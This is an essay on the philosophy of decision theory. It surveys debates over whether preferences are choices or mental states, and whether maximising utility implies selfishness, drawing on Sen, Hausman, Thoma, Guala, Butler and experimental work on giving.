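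The best argument for this position is that fields about different things can't refute each other. Econlib (2006) compares this to someone claiming that a new study of the common cat disproves a theorem about prime numbers. We could dismiss the claim without reading the study. Similarly, a brain scan showing that nothing in the traveller's head ranks cities would count against an economist who claimed that such a ranking causes her choices, but not against one who claimed only that her choices are consistent.

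The same post criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for almost making economics a separate subject by definition. They can define it that way, but then their theory is safe from psychology only because it leaves out why people choose as they do. Critics have also argued that economists' own theories need more than choices.

One problem is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The person who mistook petrol for gin chose a glass of petrol, but did not prefer petrol. Johanna Thoma, who defends a form of behaviourism, accepts part of this criticism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), and says that economists have to describe the options in a way that fits what the agent believes about them. On that description, the person chose a gin and tonic. The theory then includes some mental states, namely beliefs and perceptions, but preference between properly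 described options can still just be choice.

A harder problem is that decision theory requires preferences between things that nobody could choose between. Thoma's survey of decision theory gives John Broome's example of two outcomes, "an orange" and "an apple when the alternative is a banana". An agent with complete preferences must rank them, but nobody can offer the choice, because if the alternative to the apple is an orange, it isn't a banana. Game theorists face a similar problem when they rely on a player's preferences among outcomes that depend partly on what other players do. According to Moscati, critics found preferences of this kind even in Gul and Pesendorfer's own published model of temptation.

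*How mindless is standard economics really?* generalizes from gaps like these, arguing that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure could reveal and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer are proposing a change to economics as well as defending it from psychologists.

### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing preferences with electrons. Physicists can't see an electron directly, but they can see the trail of condensed vapour it leaves in a cloud chamber, and few people doubt that electrons exist. In the same way, economists can observe choices and infer the preferences behind them. Dietrich and List point out that the phrase "revealed preference" itself implies that behaviour is evidence of something other than behaviour.

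Dietrich and List distinguish two versions of revealed preference theory. On the epistemological version, choices are the only evidence in economics. On the ontological version, economists should not treat anything beyond choices as real. The second doesn't follow from the first, though it is easy to slide from one to the other. Archaeologists use old pots and pans as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. A mentalist could likewise agree to use only choices as evidence, though Dietrich and List see no good reason for the restriction. Scientists often find new kinds of evidence, as physicists did for the Higgs boson, and economists could also use what people say or how their bodies respond.

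Their positive argument has three premises:

1. Our best theories of economic decision-making contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories are committed to are real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

So we should provisionally accept that these relations or functions correspond to something real. Someone might object that the real thing need not be mental. Dietrich and List reply that a mental state is, at least in part, a state that plays a certain role for an agent. Beliefs represent the world and preferences motivate action, so if something in the agent plays the motivating role, that is a good reason to count it as a mental state. They add that economists' models may greatly simplify these states, as a physicist's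 model simplifies a planet.

They use a case from Amartya Sen, a critic of revealed preference theory, to show that the dispute matters in practice. A host offers a guest a large, a medium and a small apple. At home the guest would take the large one, but out of politeness takes the medium one. If the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. The guest picks medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second, so no ranking of the apples fits both choices. The guest might be following a rule of good manners, trying to win the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in particular company.

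The choices alone can't tell us which of these explanations is right, but we could ask the guest. The explanations might also predict different choices on other occasions, in which case even a behaviourist would count them as different theories. The disagreement is about explanations that predict the same choices on every occasion and differ only in, for example, what the guest would truthfully report. Dietrich and List think one of these explanations can still be the correct one, and it is hard to see why an economist would deny this except to keep economics separate from psychology.

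Moscati objects that the positive argument makes every construct in decision theory "real by fiat". The argument also assumes that our best theories agree that there are preferences. Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer developed a different approach, in which people follow simple rules and the model contains no preferences. If both approaches are among our best theories, the argument gives us both a reason to believe in preferences and a reason to believe only in rules.

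This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer from the success of economics that utilities are real, especially since many different numbers can represent the same preferences. But it doesn't help Gul and Pesendorfer much, because an economist who doubts the existence of preferences on the basis of psychologists' evidence that people follow simple rules is already using evidence about how people think.

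### Preference as an overall judgement

Daniel Hausman is also a mentalist, but according to Dietrich and List, he regards preferences as part of "commonsense reality", like tables and chairs, rather than as something like electrons. This is because they play the same role as the desires people mention every day to explain one another's behaviour. In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, he argued that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. An agent prefers one option to another if they judge it to be better, taking into account everything they consider relevant.

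This makes a preference more like a judgement than a craving. The polite guest may have a stronger appetite for the large apple but still prefer the medium one, because manners count as well. Moral commitments and beliefs about consequences can count in the same way. The main attraction of Hausman's account is that it lets preferences explain choices. "She preferred Dublin" doesn't explain why she went there if it only means that she chose Dublin, or would choose it. It does explain this if it means that she had weighed things up and judged Dublin to be better, because that judgement is both a cause of her choice and her reason for it.

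The drawback is that an agent with complete preferences must have compared everything with everything else. Hausman accepts this and says that having complete preferences would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement". He thinks people who can't compare two options aren't irrational, but can't choose between them on the basis of reasons. Erik Angner objected in 2018 that economists show little sign of using the word "preference" this way. In their work, they seem to treat preferences as simple desires that people just have. Even if Hausman has described a real state of mind, it may not be the one that economists' models are about.

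### Describing people and advising them

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that mentalism is preferable for describing agents, but that we can't do without behaviourism if we want to say how they should choose. This may seem odd, since behaviourism involves less psychology. To see why we need it for giving advice, we can ask what "maximise expected utility" means on each view.

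In an example from Thoma's survey, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat for a year and thinks there is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. The utility is 200 for a year on a seaworthy boat, 20 for a year on a storm-damaged boat, and 100 for staying at home. Living on the boat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is higher than that of staying at home.

Suppose utility is strength of desire, as most modern realists about utility think. Then she may be able to find these numbers by introspection, before she has any view about which plan is better. The calculation gives her advice she didn't already have. If she prefers to stay at home anyway, she is making a mistake, because her preference goes against the strengths of her own desires.

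Constructivists think utility is only a convenient way to represent preferences. For them, if she prefers to stay at home, then 200, 20 and 100 can't all be her utilities. We could keep the 20 and the 100 and give the good year 170, which lowers the boat's expected utility to 95. We can't use the calculation to correct her preference, because we need her preference to get the numbers.

A constructivist can still criticise her if her preferences clash. Suppose she is also indifferent between staying at home and a 4/9 chance of the good year, with storm damage otherwise. (The 100 would have come from this indifference, since 4/9 × 200 + 5/9 × 20 = 100.) A 1/2 chance of the good year is better than a 4/9 chance, so she should also prefer it to staying at home. She can resolve the clash by going to sea or by changing her mind about the 4/9 gamble, and coherence alone doesn't favour either. For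 a constructivist, then, "maximise expected utility" can only be the demand for coherence described in the previous section.

The constructivist demand is weaker but easier to defend. A realist has to explain why an agent should go by the average strength of her desires instead of, say, giving extra weight to the worst outcome. A constructivist only has to defend the axioms, because the representation theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be described as maximizing expected utility. So the many people who defend expected utility by arguing that the axioms are reasonable are relying on the constructivist reading. They may still need to explain why coherence is worth having. David Velleman argues that it makes an agent more intelligible to other people and to herself.

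Some philosophers think this demand is too weak to be useful. In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, reviewed by Buchak (2009), José Luis Bermúdez argues that if utility just measures preference and preference is just choice, decision theory can't restrict what people do in new situations, so it has too little normative force. The boat case suggests he is partly right. The agent's attitude to the 4/9 gamble does restrict what she can coherently prefer when someone first offers her the boat, but she can always avoid this restriction by giving up the old attitude.

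Bermúdez also thinks we can't use different readings of decision theory for different purposes. In his view, a theory can only be a good standard for judging people's choices if they could use it to make those choices. Buchak doubts this. We can criticise someone for overlooking an option, for example, even though they couldn't have taken it into account while deliberating. If she is right, there is no general obstacle to using different readings as Okasha proposes.

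### Coffee, tea and the details of the morning

In a 2021 paper, Thoma argues against Okasha's claim that mentalism is better for describing people, which had looked like the safer half of his proposal. Unlike older behaviourists, who distrusted all talk of minds, she agrees that we often want to explain choices by people's beliefs and desires, and she thinks decision theory can help with this. But she argues that it can help just as well, and in more cases, if we treat its preferences as only patterns of choice.

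Thoma starts with an ordinary explanation. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain that Thoma likes the taste of coffee more, but had an important meeting on the second day and thought tea would leave her less nervous. Thoma calls desires like these "coarse-grained" because they are about something quite unspecific, such as tasting coffee. This is part of why they explain so much, since the same liking for coffee also explains her choices on many other mornings.

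Now suppose the flatmate wants to build a decision-theoretic model. If the outcomes are just "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", she prefers coffee on one day and tea on the next, and no consistent ranking fits both. He can't call her indifferent either, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had misplaced it and she had needed to look for it.

So he needs more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee on a day with an important meeting. To cover other mornings, he must also include how nice the coffee is, whether she is running late, whether they are low on milk, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker. Economists have the same problem with apples and oranges. People's choices between them change with the season and the prices of other goods, so economists have to include those in the descriptions too.

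If preferences are mental states, then the ones in the model must be attitudes to these very detailed outcomes. Thoma first objects that such attitudes don't explain much. She imagines a child who swaps one mythical-creature card for another. If we ask why and the child answers "because I preferred it", we will suspect that the child is making fun of us. We wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set, or would help in a game. Replacing "it" with a long description of the card and the situation doesn't help, because we still can't tell which features the child chose the card for and which the child put up with.

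Thoma's other complaint is that people often don't have these attitudes at all. Half asleep on an ordinary morning, she might have little in mind except delicious coffee. She has never considered "coffee on a day when I have no important meeting, am not running late, and so on". But if there had been a meeting, she would have stopped and made tea. Her choices are consistent, and a decision theorist could model them, even though she never formed the attitudes that mentalism requires.

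A mentalist might say that she must have weighed everything up unconsciously, or her choices wouldn't be so consistent. Thoma doesn't deny that something like this may happen, but asks why the weighing should produce an overall attitude that then produces a choice, when it could produce the choice directly. Psychologists have models that work this way. In "decision field theory", for example, a person considers one feature of an option at a time, adds up the results, and chooses when the total crosses a threshold, which may happen before they have considered all the relevant features.

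The sleepy coffee drinker is not irrational either. She acts for a reason, since she likes coffee, and coffee may well serve her desires best overall. A theory that applied only to people who had formed an attitude to every detail would leave out a lot of sensible behaviour, including much of the shopping that economists study. It would also be hard to apply to the rats and pigeons whose choices researchers have successfully modelled with decision theory.

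Thoma concludes that we should read the preferences in these models as patterns of choice, and infer people's motives from those patterns. The flatmate notices that she drinks tea on the mornings with important meetings, and infers that she wants to stay calm. He can do this without supposing that she has an attitude to the whole morning. Inferring her motive from mental preferences would be no safer. If she acts on those preferences, we can learn as much from her choices, and if she acts against them, they don't explain what she did.

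The same argument applies to utility. If utility only represents preference, and preference is only choice, then utility doesn't describe a mental state either. If utility is meant to be real strength of desire, the problem of detail returns, because the model has to assign a number to each fully described morning. Thoma allows that people may have desires of different strengths for coffee or for calm, but she denies that the model's utilities measure them.

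One way for a mentalist to resist this is to say that we should leave out details that don't matter for the purpose at hand. If we only want to explain what Thoma does on ordinary mornings, "coffee" and "tea" are enough, and she surely has an attitude to those. Thoma accepts that such models are possible, but they stop working as soon as an important meeting comes up. Also, the level of detail needed to make someone's choices consistent may not be the level at which they have attitudes.

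The other response is that sometimes the overall judgement is what we care about. A man who decides to have an affair against his better judgement has an overall view of the matter and goes against it. Describing this as one desire beating another would leave out that he thinks he is doing the wrong thing. The example shows that some people sometimes have the attitudes Hausman describes, but it doesn't establish the claim Thoma rejects, which is that everyone whose choices fit a decision-theoretic model has them.

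Thoma's argument therefore succeeds against the idea that a good model of someone's choices is enough to show that its preferences and utilities are in the person's head. It is less successful as general advice to economists. Moscati, discussing a companion paper of hers, agrees that treating the mind as a black box has benefits but objects that she doesn't consider the drawbacks. When people systematically violate the axioms, studying their mental processes may be the best way to find out why, and Thoma concedes that doing so can then be desirable.

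### Neither behavioural nor mental

Francesco Guala thinks both sides misunderstand what a preference is. In *Preferences* (2019), he argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many causes. On his view, someone who prefers tea to coffee before a meeting is disposed, given what they believe, to choose tea in those circumstances.

Fragility is a disposition. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, and each will break if dropped, but for different physical reasons. Similarly, a committee, a jellyfish, a robot and a person might all be disposed to choose one option over another. The cause is mostly psychological in the person but not in the jellyfish, so Guala thinks a mentalist reading is legitimate for the person. This difference in causes explains why economists, who apply the same models to households, companies and animals, don't like to commit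 to one interpretation.

This view fits the sleepy coffee drinker well. She can be disposed to switch to tea if there is a meeting without having thought about it, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The view also handles the person who drank petrol, because the disposition to drink it depended on the belief that it was gin. But saying that the child was disposed to swap the card doesn't explain the swap much better than "because I preferred it" does. Guala's view identifies what economists can say without doing psychology, but leaves open what causes people's choices.

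In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) replies to Angner, Guala and Thoma and concedes little. He still holds that preferences in economics are and ought to be overall comparative judgements, that the theory of rational choice reformulates everyday explanations of behaviour, and that revealed preference theory is "completely untenable".

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, also argues against reviving the theory, and identifies two common arguments against it. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The second is that preferences are supposed to cause choices, which they can't do if they are just patterns in those choices. Thoma replied to the first by describing the options as the agent sees them. The second is harder to answer, because a pattern of choices includes the choice we are trying to explain.

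Vredenburgh (2024), in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, sets out conditions under which behavioural preferences can give good causal explanations. One condition is that many different states could underlie the same preference. Others are that we can't separate the agent's own preferences from the environment that produces the behaviour, and that the environment is itself an important cause.

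A market is the easiest place to see how this could work. Suppose the price of petrol goes up and drivers buy less of it. Some of them are short of money, some are annoyed with the oil companies, and some have just got used to the bus. The rise in price explains the fall in sales, and an economist can say how sensitive drivers are to prices without knowing their reasons. Don Ross has defended Gul and Pesendorfer on similar grounds, arguing that economics is mainly about markets and that the choices Gul and Pesendorfer have in mind are those of whole populations. Moscati replies that economists have also spent some forty years building models of individual decisions, and that Ross's defence doesn't help us interpret those.

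So behaviourism works best for predicting what a large number of people will do. Thoma and Hausman agree that explaining why a particular person acted requires knowing that person's motives, but they disagree about whether the decision theorist's model already includes those motives or we have to infer them from it.

### A real desire can be for someone else's good

Even if utilities are real mental states, we still have to say what those states are about. Thoma points out in a survey that if utility is pleasure, as Bentham held, and rationality requires me to maximise my own expected pleasure, then I can never rationally make somebody else happier if doing so leaves me less happy.

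This is one reason modern realists usually say that utility measures the strength of a desire, or how far the agent's desires are satisfied. People can strongly desire someone else's happiness, and their desire is satisfied if that person is happy, whether or not it makes them happier themselves.

A realist can therefore say that utility explains why the mother accepts hardships for her children's sake, even though the life she chooses is worse for her.

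## Does maximising utility mean acting selfishly?

The mother who accepts hardships for her children has a utility function, and she maximises it. If utility were her own advantage, her sacrifice would have to be either selfish or a mistake. People who think that a utility maximiser must be selfish usually run together three claims:

- People act on their own preferences. Decision theory makes this true by definition, because an agent's utility function represents that agent's preferences and the theory assumes that the agent chooses accordingly.
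- People care only about their own welfare. This is an empirical claim about motives, and the mother looks like a counterexample.
- Rational people care only about their own welfare. This is a normative claim, and it implies that the mother is making a mistake.

The definition implies neither the empirical claim nor the normative one, because a preference can be mine without being about me. In *Reasons for Altruism*, the philosopher David Schmidtz distinguishes preferences *of* oneself from preferences *regarding* oneself. The mother's wish that her children do well is a preference of hers, but it regards them. In *Practical Reason and Preference*, Morris and Ripstein make the same point about interests and suggest that the confusion comes partly from the habit of illustrating the theory with sums of money.

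Many economists have agreed that maximising utility need not mean acting selfishly. Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, quotes Lionel Robbins, who said that as far as economists are concerned, people can be "pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics, pure sensualists" or, more probably, mixtures of these. The selfish agent in many economic models, often called *Homo economicus*, comes from adding an assumption about motives to the theory of choice.

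### How "own utility" changes its meaning

Francis Edgeworth, who imagined the hedonimeter, wrote in 1881 that economics starts from the principle that self-interest alone moves people. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, points out that Edgeworth also called the real man of his century "for the most part an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian", and asks why he built a theory on an assumption he didn't think was true of people in general.

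Economists assumed that people are selfish partly because Edgeworth considered the assumption good enough for war and trade. Many economists since Adam Smith had also wanted to know whether self-interested people trading in markets would produce a good result for everyone. Answering that question requires assuming selfish agents, whether or not real people are selfish.

Sen also describes a simpler route to the selfish agent, which he calls "definitional egoism". It works like this:

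1. You choose x when you could have had y, so an economist says that you prefer x.
2. The economist gives x a higher number than y and calls the number your personal utility.
3. You have therefore maximised your own utility.
4. So you have acted in your own interest.

The argument goes wrong only in the last step. In step 3, "your own utility" means a number that represents your choices, but step 4 treats it as a measure of how well your life goes. As Sen says, a consistent person will seem to maximise their own utility in this "enchanted world of definitions" whether they are an egoist, "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Only a person who chooses inconsistently can avoid seeming to maximise their own utility in this sense.

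Economists often call choices rational if they are consistent, and they describe every consistent chooser as maximising their own utility. Because "own utility" sounds like self-interest, it is easy to infer the normative claim that rationality requires self-interest. Generosity then starts to look like something that economists need to explain away.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, had objected to a similar argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. The argument was that every desire I have is a form of self-love, because the desire is mine and so is the satisfaction I get from fulfilling it. Butler replied that, by this definition, no creature could ever act from anything but self-love. We would still need different words for someone who coolly calculates their own advantage and someone who knowingly ruins themselves to help a friend or take revenge on an enemy.

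### Sympathy and commitment

Sen thinks it matters how people depart from self-interest, and he distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Sympathy makes one person's welfare depend on another's. In his example, you feel sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. Commitment, in its simplest form, is choosing something that you expect to leave you worse off than another option would. You show commitment if knowing about the torture doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

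He illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second immediately takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair, but says he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small apple. This would be a good answer if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend with the large one. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment to good manners or fairness, and expected the same from his friend.

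Commitment is harder to recognise when the act also serves the person's own welfare. Someone may return a lost wallet out of duty, but returning it also spares them the guilt of keeping it. Sen therefore offers a broader definition that includes acts that best serve the person's welfare, as long as the person would still have done them in some situation where they did not. If the finder would return the wallet even if keeping it carried no risk of guilt, returning it counts as commitment.

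It is less clear that acting from sympathy is selfish. Sen says it can be seen as egoistic "in an important sense", because a sympathetic person is pleased by other people's pleasure and pained by their pain. Schmidtz disagrees, arguing that whether a preference is egoistic depends on its content, not on whose preference it is.

*On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) helps explain the disagreement. Sympathy can be just a feeling, as when someone is happy to hear that a friend has recovered from an illness. They haven't acted, so there is no motive to call selfish. When sympathy does lead someone to act, they may want the friend to recover so that they feel better themselves, or they may want the recovery for its own sake, with the good feeling as a side effect. They may expect the good feeling in both cases, but only the first motive is selfish in the ordinary sense. Peacock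 argues that even Sen's use of "egoistic" doesn't imply that a sympathetic person aims to maximise their own welfare.

### Too many jobs for one ranking

Sen's main complaint is that economists expect one preference ranking to represent a person's interests, show what makes them better off, summarise what they think they should do and describe what they actually choose. These can differ. In a play by George Bernard Shaw that Sen discusses, Richard Dudgeon is ready to be hanged in another man's place. He denies doing it out of love for the man or the man's wife. He says he simply could not save himself by sending another man to be hanged.

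A ranking of Dudgeon's choices puts being hanged above going free, although going free is surely better for his welfare. If economists use a single ranking for both choice and welfare, they have to say either that hanging is better for him or that he didn't really choose it. A person who saw no difference between the two rankings would be consistent, but Sen calls such a person a "rational fool".

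He proposes that we rank the rankings themselves. One ranking orders the available actions by my welfare, including the pleasures and pains of sympathy, and another orders them by my interests without those feelings. A third describes what I actually choose, and a fourth is the one my morality most approves of. My morality might put the fourth ranking first, my actual choices second, my welfare with sympathy third, and my interests without sympathy last. This order is much more informative than simply identifying the most moral ranking, because it also shows how bad it is to fall short in different ways.

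The same device can describe someone who wishes they had different tastes, such as a smoker who would rather not like smoking. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) discusses a person who prefers lamb but wishes they liked vegetarian food more. Because of that wish, the person may order the vegetarian dish while still liking lamb better. People's choices reveal at most one of these rankings, and Sen thinks we also need introspection and discussion to find the others.

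Sen thinks commitment probably has little effect on most shopping, apart from the occasional boycott, but matters more for public goods such as roads and parks. If a city charges people according to how much they say a new park is worth to them, a selfish person will understate the amount, and economists have designed schemes to prevent this. Sen doubts that people always give whatever answer pays best. He imagines a world in which they do. A stranger asks the way to the railway station, and a man points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open it and check for anything valuable.

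Commitment also matters at work, because no employer can supervise and reward every bit of effort. It can be limited to a group, as when people are loyal to a family, a trade union or a social class. It also need not be especially noble, since business rivals may trust one another to keep prices high.

In later work, Sen separated three assumptions that people often group together as self-interest. The definitions below follow Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*.

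| Assumption | What it means | Someone who does not fit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-centred welfare | My welfare depends only on my own consumption and the richness of my own life | A father whose day is ruined by his daughter's bad news |
| Self-welfare goal | My only goal is to maximise my own welfare | A donor who wants a famine to end even if she never hears about it |
| Self-goal choice | I choose only on the basis of my own goals | A passenger who follows a rule of courtesy that serves none of his goals |

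Osmani says that Gary Becker and the economists who followed him dropped the assumption of self-centred welfare by allowing other people's consumption to affect a person's utility, but kept the other two assumptions. Sen's most controversial claim is that rational people can also violate self-goal choice. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, he says that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals already include concern for others.

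### Can a preference include a commitment?

Daniel Hausman replied to Sen in a 2005 article, *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*. He agrees that choices don't define preferences and that many considerations affect what people choose. But he thinks economists should keep one meaning of "preference" and study what shapes preferences, instead of recognising several kinds.

Hausman thinks of a preference as an overall judgement, so Dudgeon's unwillingness to let another man hang counts towards his preference. Dudgeon therefore prefers to be hanged, although it is terrible for him. Sen describes commitment as choosing against one's preferences, but Hausman counts it among the things that determine what a person prefers.

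Sen and Hausman can both say that Dudgeon is not selfish and that his choice doesn't show what is good for him. Sen keeps his main point against the rational fool, that choice and welfare are different. Hausman keeps the standard link between preference and choice, so a utility function can represent a committed person as well as a selfish one.

Hausman's view creates a problem for economists who use preferences to measure welfare. If preferences can include commitments, giving people what they prefer may not make them better off, and economists need a separate argument that it does. On Sen's view, people can choose against their preferences, so we still need a theory of how their welfare and their commitments combine to produce a choice. Sen admits that ranking the rankings provides only a structure in which to build such a theory.

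The dispute over self-goal choice is about more than a word. In one of Sen's later examples, a plane passenger in a window seat pulls down the blind because his neighbour wants to play a computer game, though he enjoys the sunshine and thinks the game is a waste of time. Sen thinks the passenger can do this without making the game one of his own goals. Philip Pettit, in *Construing Sen on commitment*, suggests that the passenger has formed a new goal for the occasion, one that puts the other person's good first. If Pettit is right, commitment fits the ordinary picture on which people act on their own beliefs and desires.

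Pettit's description seems reasonable, but it doesn't imply that the passenger is any more selfish. A goal he adopts only because his neighbour asked is his own in the same thin sense that all his preferences are. The remaining question is how he deliberates, and a utility function that ranks "blind down" above "blind up" is consistent with either answer.

### A prisoner's dilemma between generous players

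The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of how rational people can end up with a bad result, and it is easy to read as a story about selfishness. In this version, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows each player's winnings in dollars, with yours first.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
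| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If you care only about your own money, you should defect. This gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. If the other player reasons the same way, you both get 1, when you could both have had 3 by cooperating.

Now suppose each player also cares about the other's money. A player's utility is their own winnings plus *w* times the other player's, where *w* is 0 for a completely selfish player and 1 for someone who values both people's money equally. Your utilities are then as follows.

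| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| You defect | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives you more utility than defecting when 3 + 3*w* > 5, or *w* > 2/3. If the other player defects, it does so when 5*w* > 1 + *w*, or *w* > 1/4. So when *w* is above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. With *w* = 0.8, for example, cooperating gives you a utility of 5.4 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 1.8 against a defector.

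Below 1/4, defection is always better, as it was for the selfish player. Between 1/4 and 2/3, your best move is the opposite of the other player's. You would defect against a cooperator, but you would cooperate with a defector because you would rather give them 5 than leave both of you with 1.

The formal theory is the same for every value of *w*, so a maximiser, whether a person or a computer program, can have any of these utility functions. The value of *w* doesn't identify a motive. A player with *w* = 0.8 may enjoy the other player's winnings, or may take no pleasure in them but think it right to count them. Sen suggests that players might instead ask what preferences they would like each other to have, and then act as if they had those preferences themselves.

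But unselfish people can still face a prisoner's dilemma. Morris and Ripstein describe parents who buy larger and larger cars to protect their children in accidents. Each family's children are safer in a larger car, whatever other parents drive, but larger cars make the roads more dangerous for everyone's children. All the parents would be better off if everyone drove a small car. The dilemma arises because the parents care about different children.

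### What we can learn from how people play

Ken Binmore, who named the causal utility fallacy, would say that our generous players were never in a prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists usually put everything that matters to the players into the payoffs, so the payoffs are utilities, not dollars. Binmore also says that payoffs are revealed preferences. We ask what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had cooperated. If he would defect, we give him a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating. We then ask what he would do if he knew that she had defected. If he would defect in both cases, he will also defect when he doesn't know her choice.

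Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts that rational players defect in a true one-off prisoner's dilemma, and that someone who cooperates can't have had those payoffs. But he gives two arguments that players' choices in a game can't define its payoffs.

One reason is that an observer sees only what the players do. If the theory describes them correctly, they play an equilibrium, and the observer never sees what they would have done in the rest of the game. The other reason is that players choose between strategies, not between all the possible outcomes. Adam can't choose between "we both cooperate" and "we both defect", but his payoffs have to rank them. Binmore's questions about what Adam would do if he knew Eve's move don't solve this problem, because they describe a different situation, in which Eve has already moved and Adam faces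 an ordinary decision on his own.

Suppose both players cooperate in the dollar game. We would expect this if *w* is 0.7 for each of them, and also if it is 1. But a player with *w* = 0.7 would rather exploit the other player than be exploited, with utilities of 5 and 3.5, while a player with *w* = 1 is indifferent. Lehtinen concludes that payoffs represent preferences which game theorists have to discover or assume in some way other than by observing play. So one round of cooperation doesn't show that each player was doing what was best for themselves.

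James Andreoni and John Miller used a better method in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). They asked 176 people to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, and varied what the tokens were worth. In one problem, participants divided 40 tokens, each worth three points if they kept it and one point if they gave it to the partner. Another problem reversed these values. Each point was worth ten cents. Most participants faced eight of these problems, and the other 34 faced eleven.

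The researchers wanted to know whether the choices obeyed the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Roughly, if your choices show that you like one division at least as much as another, you should not choose the second when you could have had the first with tokens to spare. Suppose you have 60 tokens, each worth two points if you keep it and one if you give it away. You keep 10 and give away 50, so you get 20 points and your partner gets 50. Then the values switch. You keep 50 and give away 10, so you get 50 points and your partner gets 20. Each time, you could have had the division you rejected with 15 tokens left over. No ranking in which more points are better can explain both choices.

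Only 18 of the 176 participants violated the axiom, and only three of them did so by more than a small amount. This is good evidence of consistency, because Andreoni and Miller calculated that most people choosing at random would have violated it. Unselfish participants were consistent too. Forty people kept everything every time, 25 always gave both people the same number of points, and 11 always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The researchers matched each of the remaining, less clear-cut participants to the nearest of these patterns. In total, they classified about 47% of all participants as selfish, 30% as equalisers and 22% as maximising the total points.

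So a utility function can describe most of these people's giving, and for many of them it has to include the other person's money. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that generous choices are too inconsistent for the theory to describe, and against the claim that everyone maximises their own earnings. It is weaker evidence about motives, because someone who always splits the money equally may enjoy fairness, think it a duty, or want to impress the experimenters. The sums were small and the setting was a laboratory, so the percentages may not apply to larger sacrifices.

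### Are generous people after a pleasant feeling?

Someone who still thinks everyone is selfish can say that the givers gave in order to feel good. This is a form of psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure and the avoidance of pain.

Butler's best-known argument is against this view. He observed that we get pleasure from eating food but not from swallowing a stone, and explained that this is because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from getting something we already wanted. So we must want some things other than pleasure, or there would be nothing for that pleasure to come from. In the same way, the mother is pleased when her children do well because she wanted them to do well. If she had cared only about her own pleasure, the news would not have pleased her.

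Butler's argument shows that we can't infer a selfish motive just from the fact that someone enjoys helping. It is less successful as a refutation of hedonism. Some pleasures, such as the smell of a flower, don't seem to depend on any earlier desire. Butler also shows only that people want things other than pleasure, not that they want them for their own sake. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 1992 that a desire for food might itself be a means to pleasure, since a hungry person may want to eat because they expect it to feel good.

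We could ask the mother whether she would rather her children did well without her ever finding out, or did badly while she happily believed they were doing well. If she chooses their success, the obvious explanation is that she cares about it for its own sake. A hedonist could still say she chose it because the thought of being deceived upset her while she was deciding. This is hard to rule out, but the hedonist then has to explain why the thought upsets her so much if she doesn't care about her children.

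Anna Kusser and Wolfgang Spohn developed a version of Butler's criticism for decision theory in 1992. They argue that the usual derivation of expected utilities fails in a very common situation, when the outcomes include psychological states, such as pleasure, that the agent values for their own sake. The derivation fails because the pleasure something brings can depend on how much the agent wants it, which is what the calculation was supposed to determine.

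Suppose, as a toy example, that a climber values reaching a summit only for the pleasure it will give her, and that this pleasure is always half the utility, U, she attaches to getting there. Then U = 0.5U, so U = 0 and she has no reason to climb. If the pleasure instead equals the utility, then U = U, which is true of every number, so she can't use the calculation to decide whether to go. Now suppose the pleasure is again half the utility, but she also wants to reach the summit for its own sake, with a strength of 3. Then U = 3 + 0.5U, so U = 6. Half of this utility is pleasure, which she gets only because she wants more than the pleasure.

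The example applies to much of the satisfaction people get from helping others or achieving something difficult. Those are the cases in which hedonists most need to say that the satisfaction was the real goal. The example doesn't apply to pleasures that don't depend on desire, such as a warm bath on a cold day.

### Does rationality require self-interest?

Generosity could be irrational even if it is common, but instrumental rationality gives no reason to think so, because it requires only that people choose suitable means to their ends, whether those ends are generous or selfish. Someone who says that rational people care only about themselves is making a claim about which ends are sound, and needs to argue for it.

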